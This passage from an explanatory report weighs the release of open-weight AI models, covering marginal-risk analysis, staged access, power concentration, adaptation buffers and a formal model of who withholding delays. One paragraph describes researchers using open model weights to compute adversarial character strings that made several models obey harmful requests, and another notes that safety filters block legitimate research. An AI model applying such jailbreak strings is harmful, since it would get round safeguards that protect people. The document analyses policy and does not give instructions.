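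Yet Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict limits on release. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so holding a model back gains months at most, which would do little for a hospital that needs years to improve its defences. They also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders, who have better access to their own systems, came to rely on these tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such shifts have been painful, as when 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet.

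The alternatives to publishing a model have weaknesses too. Seger and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and giving vetted researchers a private copy or special access to the developer's service. But private copies can leak, as LLaMA's did, and the developer usually decides who gets access, so a company could pick an auditor it expects to be lenient, as Seger and colleagues recognize.

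### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models, web searches and other tools already allow. Withholding a model doesn't reduce risk if the model only repeats facts that anyone can find on Wikipedia.

Their method has six steps, which they applied to the automated search for software flaws:

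| Step | Answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools and need only one flaw that works |
| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, the same tools in defenders' hands, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open-weight model; closed developers also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
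| Ease of defending | Models can improve fuzzers and explain malicious code, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't tip the balance |

They judged this marginal risk to be low. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on an ordinary laptop.

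They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. Six of the studies, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of hacking, skipped or only partly completed at least one step. Those studies may still be right, but they don't show by themselves that release adds danger.

The hacking answers are out of date because an open-weight model has since built working browser exploits. The lack of evidence in the fourth row is therefore no longer reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues warn against lumping different hacking threats together, so building exploits needs its own analysis. The result would depend heavily on whether defenders keep the better tools.

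Marginal risk can also mislead when releases follow one another, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose that each of 20 releases adds 5 percent to the risk that existed just before it:

1.05^20 ≈ 2.65

A series of releases can more than double the total risk even if each one passes a test that allows a 5 percent increase. This is a practical danger because OpenAI gave marginal harm more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes setting a tolerable level of risk in advance and comparing each release with that level.

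Kapoor and colleagues don't offer their method as a complete rule for release. The method doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Research and the concentration of power

Releasing a model's weights has benefits that a study of misuse leaves out. Researchers need them to examine how the model works internally, and they need the model to stay the same. Companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents others from repeating earlier experiments. Safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as simulations of online behavior that include insults.

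Seger and colleagues reply that special access could meet many of these needs. They also describe how researchers used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The method also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Public weights had made closed models easier to attack, but they had also let researchers find and publish a weakness that a criminal would have kept secret.

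Weights alone don't support every kind of research, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the benefits of a release depend on how much else the developer shares.

The argument about power is that only a few rich companies can train the best models, and a company that keeps its model closed decides who may use it and what it will refuse to do. As more work and information pass through these models, those decisions affect more of public life. Publishing the weights lets other people make those decisions themselves. Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, raised this concern about concentrated power in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman added that many of these companies are in Western countries and can impose their values on users elsewhere.

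David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who study the technology industry, object that open weights leave most of this power in place. Kapoor and colleagues cite Widder's work and partly agree. They expect open models to increase competition among businesses that build on them, but not among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

Figures cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) support the objection. Closed models accounted for 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that limited access to computing power keeps influence with a small group even when models are open.

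However, market share doesn't measure one benefit of open weights. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 can't remove a model from its users' own machines. Open weights protect users from a sudden cut-off and from one company's rules, but they don't give users the means to build the next model.

### Spending the delay on defence

A middle position holds that restriction can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and that society should use the delay to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against trying to block access to dangerous models indefinitely. She calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still act.

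An indefinite block gets harder to enforce as the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the possible preparations by the point at which they take effect. One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access:

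- **Avoidance:** the company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- **Defence:** it trains staff to recognize such emails and lets very few people open sensitive files.
- **Remedy:** it keeps some false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful.

These measures work whether the criminal's model is open or closed. But the middle position can succeed only if the delay is long enough, defenders have access to the restricted model, and people install the fixes.

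In the clearest recent case, the delay for building exploits was under five months. Toner suggests that developers could gain time by holding back open releases somewhat longer, and that testers could forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner warns that this may still not be enough, because someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

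Access was limited too, both for defenders outside Project Glasswing and for Hugging Face's investigators.

Getting people to install updates may be the hardest condition to meet. Seger and colleagues report that developers and users of open-source software usually fail to apply updates, even when the licence requires it. Many don't know that an update exists, and some updates don't work with their other programs.

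Governments have so far spent little on protecting society against AI risks. Bengio and colleagues mention British grants of up to £4 million in total for this purpose, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but for a range of causes. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on which protective measures work. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect this work because getting many agencies to cooperate is harder than signing an order to a few AI companies.

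### Whom a delay holds back

A company that withholds a model delays only the people who have no other way to get the same ability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around this point. A laboratory already has a model that is both useful and dangerous, and it can choose among four policies:

- keep the model as a controlled service
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later
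- publish the weights with safeguards
- publish them with almost no restrictions

While a model is closed, sophisticated attackers, such as states and organized criminals, look for a substitute. This could be stolen weights, a distilled copy, an account bought through a middleman or a rival's open release. Defenders look for substitutes too, but many have less money and fewer options. Opportunistic attackers mostly choose whatever is free and easy to use.

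A substitute for a withheld model can arrive by several routes, and the overall yearly rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a year for theft, 0.25 for distillation and 0.5 for a foreign release. The total is 0.95, so the average wait is 1 / 0.95 years, or about 12.6 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait only to 16 months.

How long an attacker has to wait therefore depends on the attacker, not just on the lag between two release dates. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after five months, a spy agency that stole the closed model's weights in the first month waited only one month. A small gang without servers may have to wait longer, for a version that runs on cheap hardware. Another attacker may not have to wait at all, because an older model is good enough for the job.

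Commey's model gives the chance that a group has found a substitute after t years:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

Publishing the weights raises that chance to 1, so it adds e^(−rate × t). The table uses a period of one year and two sets of invented rates:

| | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Release adds for attackers | Release adds for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding helps | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
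| Withholding harms | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The first row could describe a service that sells freely to defenders and keeps most attackers out. Most defenders would have the ability within a year even without a release, so a release would mainly help attackers. In the second row, criminals buy stolen accounts, while small hospitals can't afford access or don't qualify for it. Withholding the model then mostly keeps the ability from the hospitals. Both rows assume that a unit of ability does as much harm when an attacker has it as it prevents when a defender has it.

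Including opportunistic attackers can reverse the second result. They have almost no substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the full ability. If they do 0.7 of harm on the same scale, a release adds 0.22 + 0.7 = 0.92 of harm and 0.82 of protection, so withholding is better.

Safeguards can tip the balance back, even though experts can remove them. Commey's illustrative values have safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 percent less useful to defenders:

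harm: 0.22 + 0.7 × 0.38 ≈ 0.49

protection: 0.82 × 0.87 ≈ 0.71

For a period of early access to give defenders a head start, they must have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate d, attackers find substitutes at a rate a, and the window lasts w years, the chance of success is:

d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))

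With attackers' rate at 0.95, this gives:

| Average time defenders need | 5-month window | 12-month window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 55% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 years | 16% | 26% | 34% |

Holding a model back for longer can't fully make up for slow defenders, because attackers often find another route before the defenders are ready. A large software company might belong in the first row and a hospital in the second.

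These numbers only illustrate the argument, since nobody has measured the rates. Commey ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent, a controlled service in 18 percent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 percent. But the controlled service's share ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely Commey varied the inputs. The model also treats attackers' and defenders' waits as independent, although a rival's open release would reach both on the same day.

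Better data on how quickly people repair software flaws would help more than a better formula. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes on reports of flaws found with AI, but it gave no figures on repair times. A company's own view of whether to publish a model is a poor substitute, because the company earns subscription fees from a closed model whether or not secrecy protects anyone, and it can win customers with an open one even if misuse harms other people.

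### Openness and the speed of progress

Open disclosure also seems to speed up research, according to *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which studied 19 programming contests with 45,914 entries. In the earlier contests, everyone could see and copy the best solution so far. In later ones, the organizers hid all solutions for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as hidden phases of the same length.

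Secrecy also favoured whoever was already ahead. In data-science contests where competitors couldn't see one another's work, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly steady rate, while everyone else's rate fell sharply. Yin and Wang expect the same pattern in AI, which would strengthen the argument about concentrated power.

The factor of 2.3 probably doesn't apply directly to frontier models. It counts every record, however small the improvement, and copying a leading solution makes small improvements easy. The contestants could also see how the best entry worked and immediately modify it. Open weights reveal much less about how a model was made, and improving a frontier model costs far more than editing a contest entry.

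Faster progress counts in favour of release if defenders mainly lack good methods, because more people can then work on finding and repairing flaws. But if the repairs exist and the difficulty is installing them, faster progress is a reason to hold models back, because shared research might give attackers a new method months earlier without shortening the two years a hospital might need to replace its old equipment.
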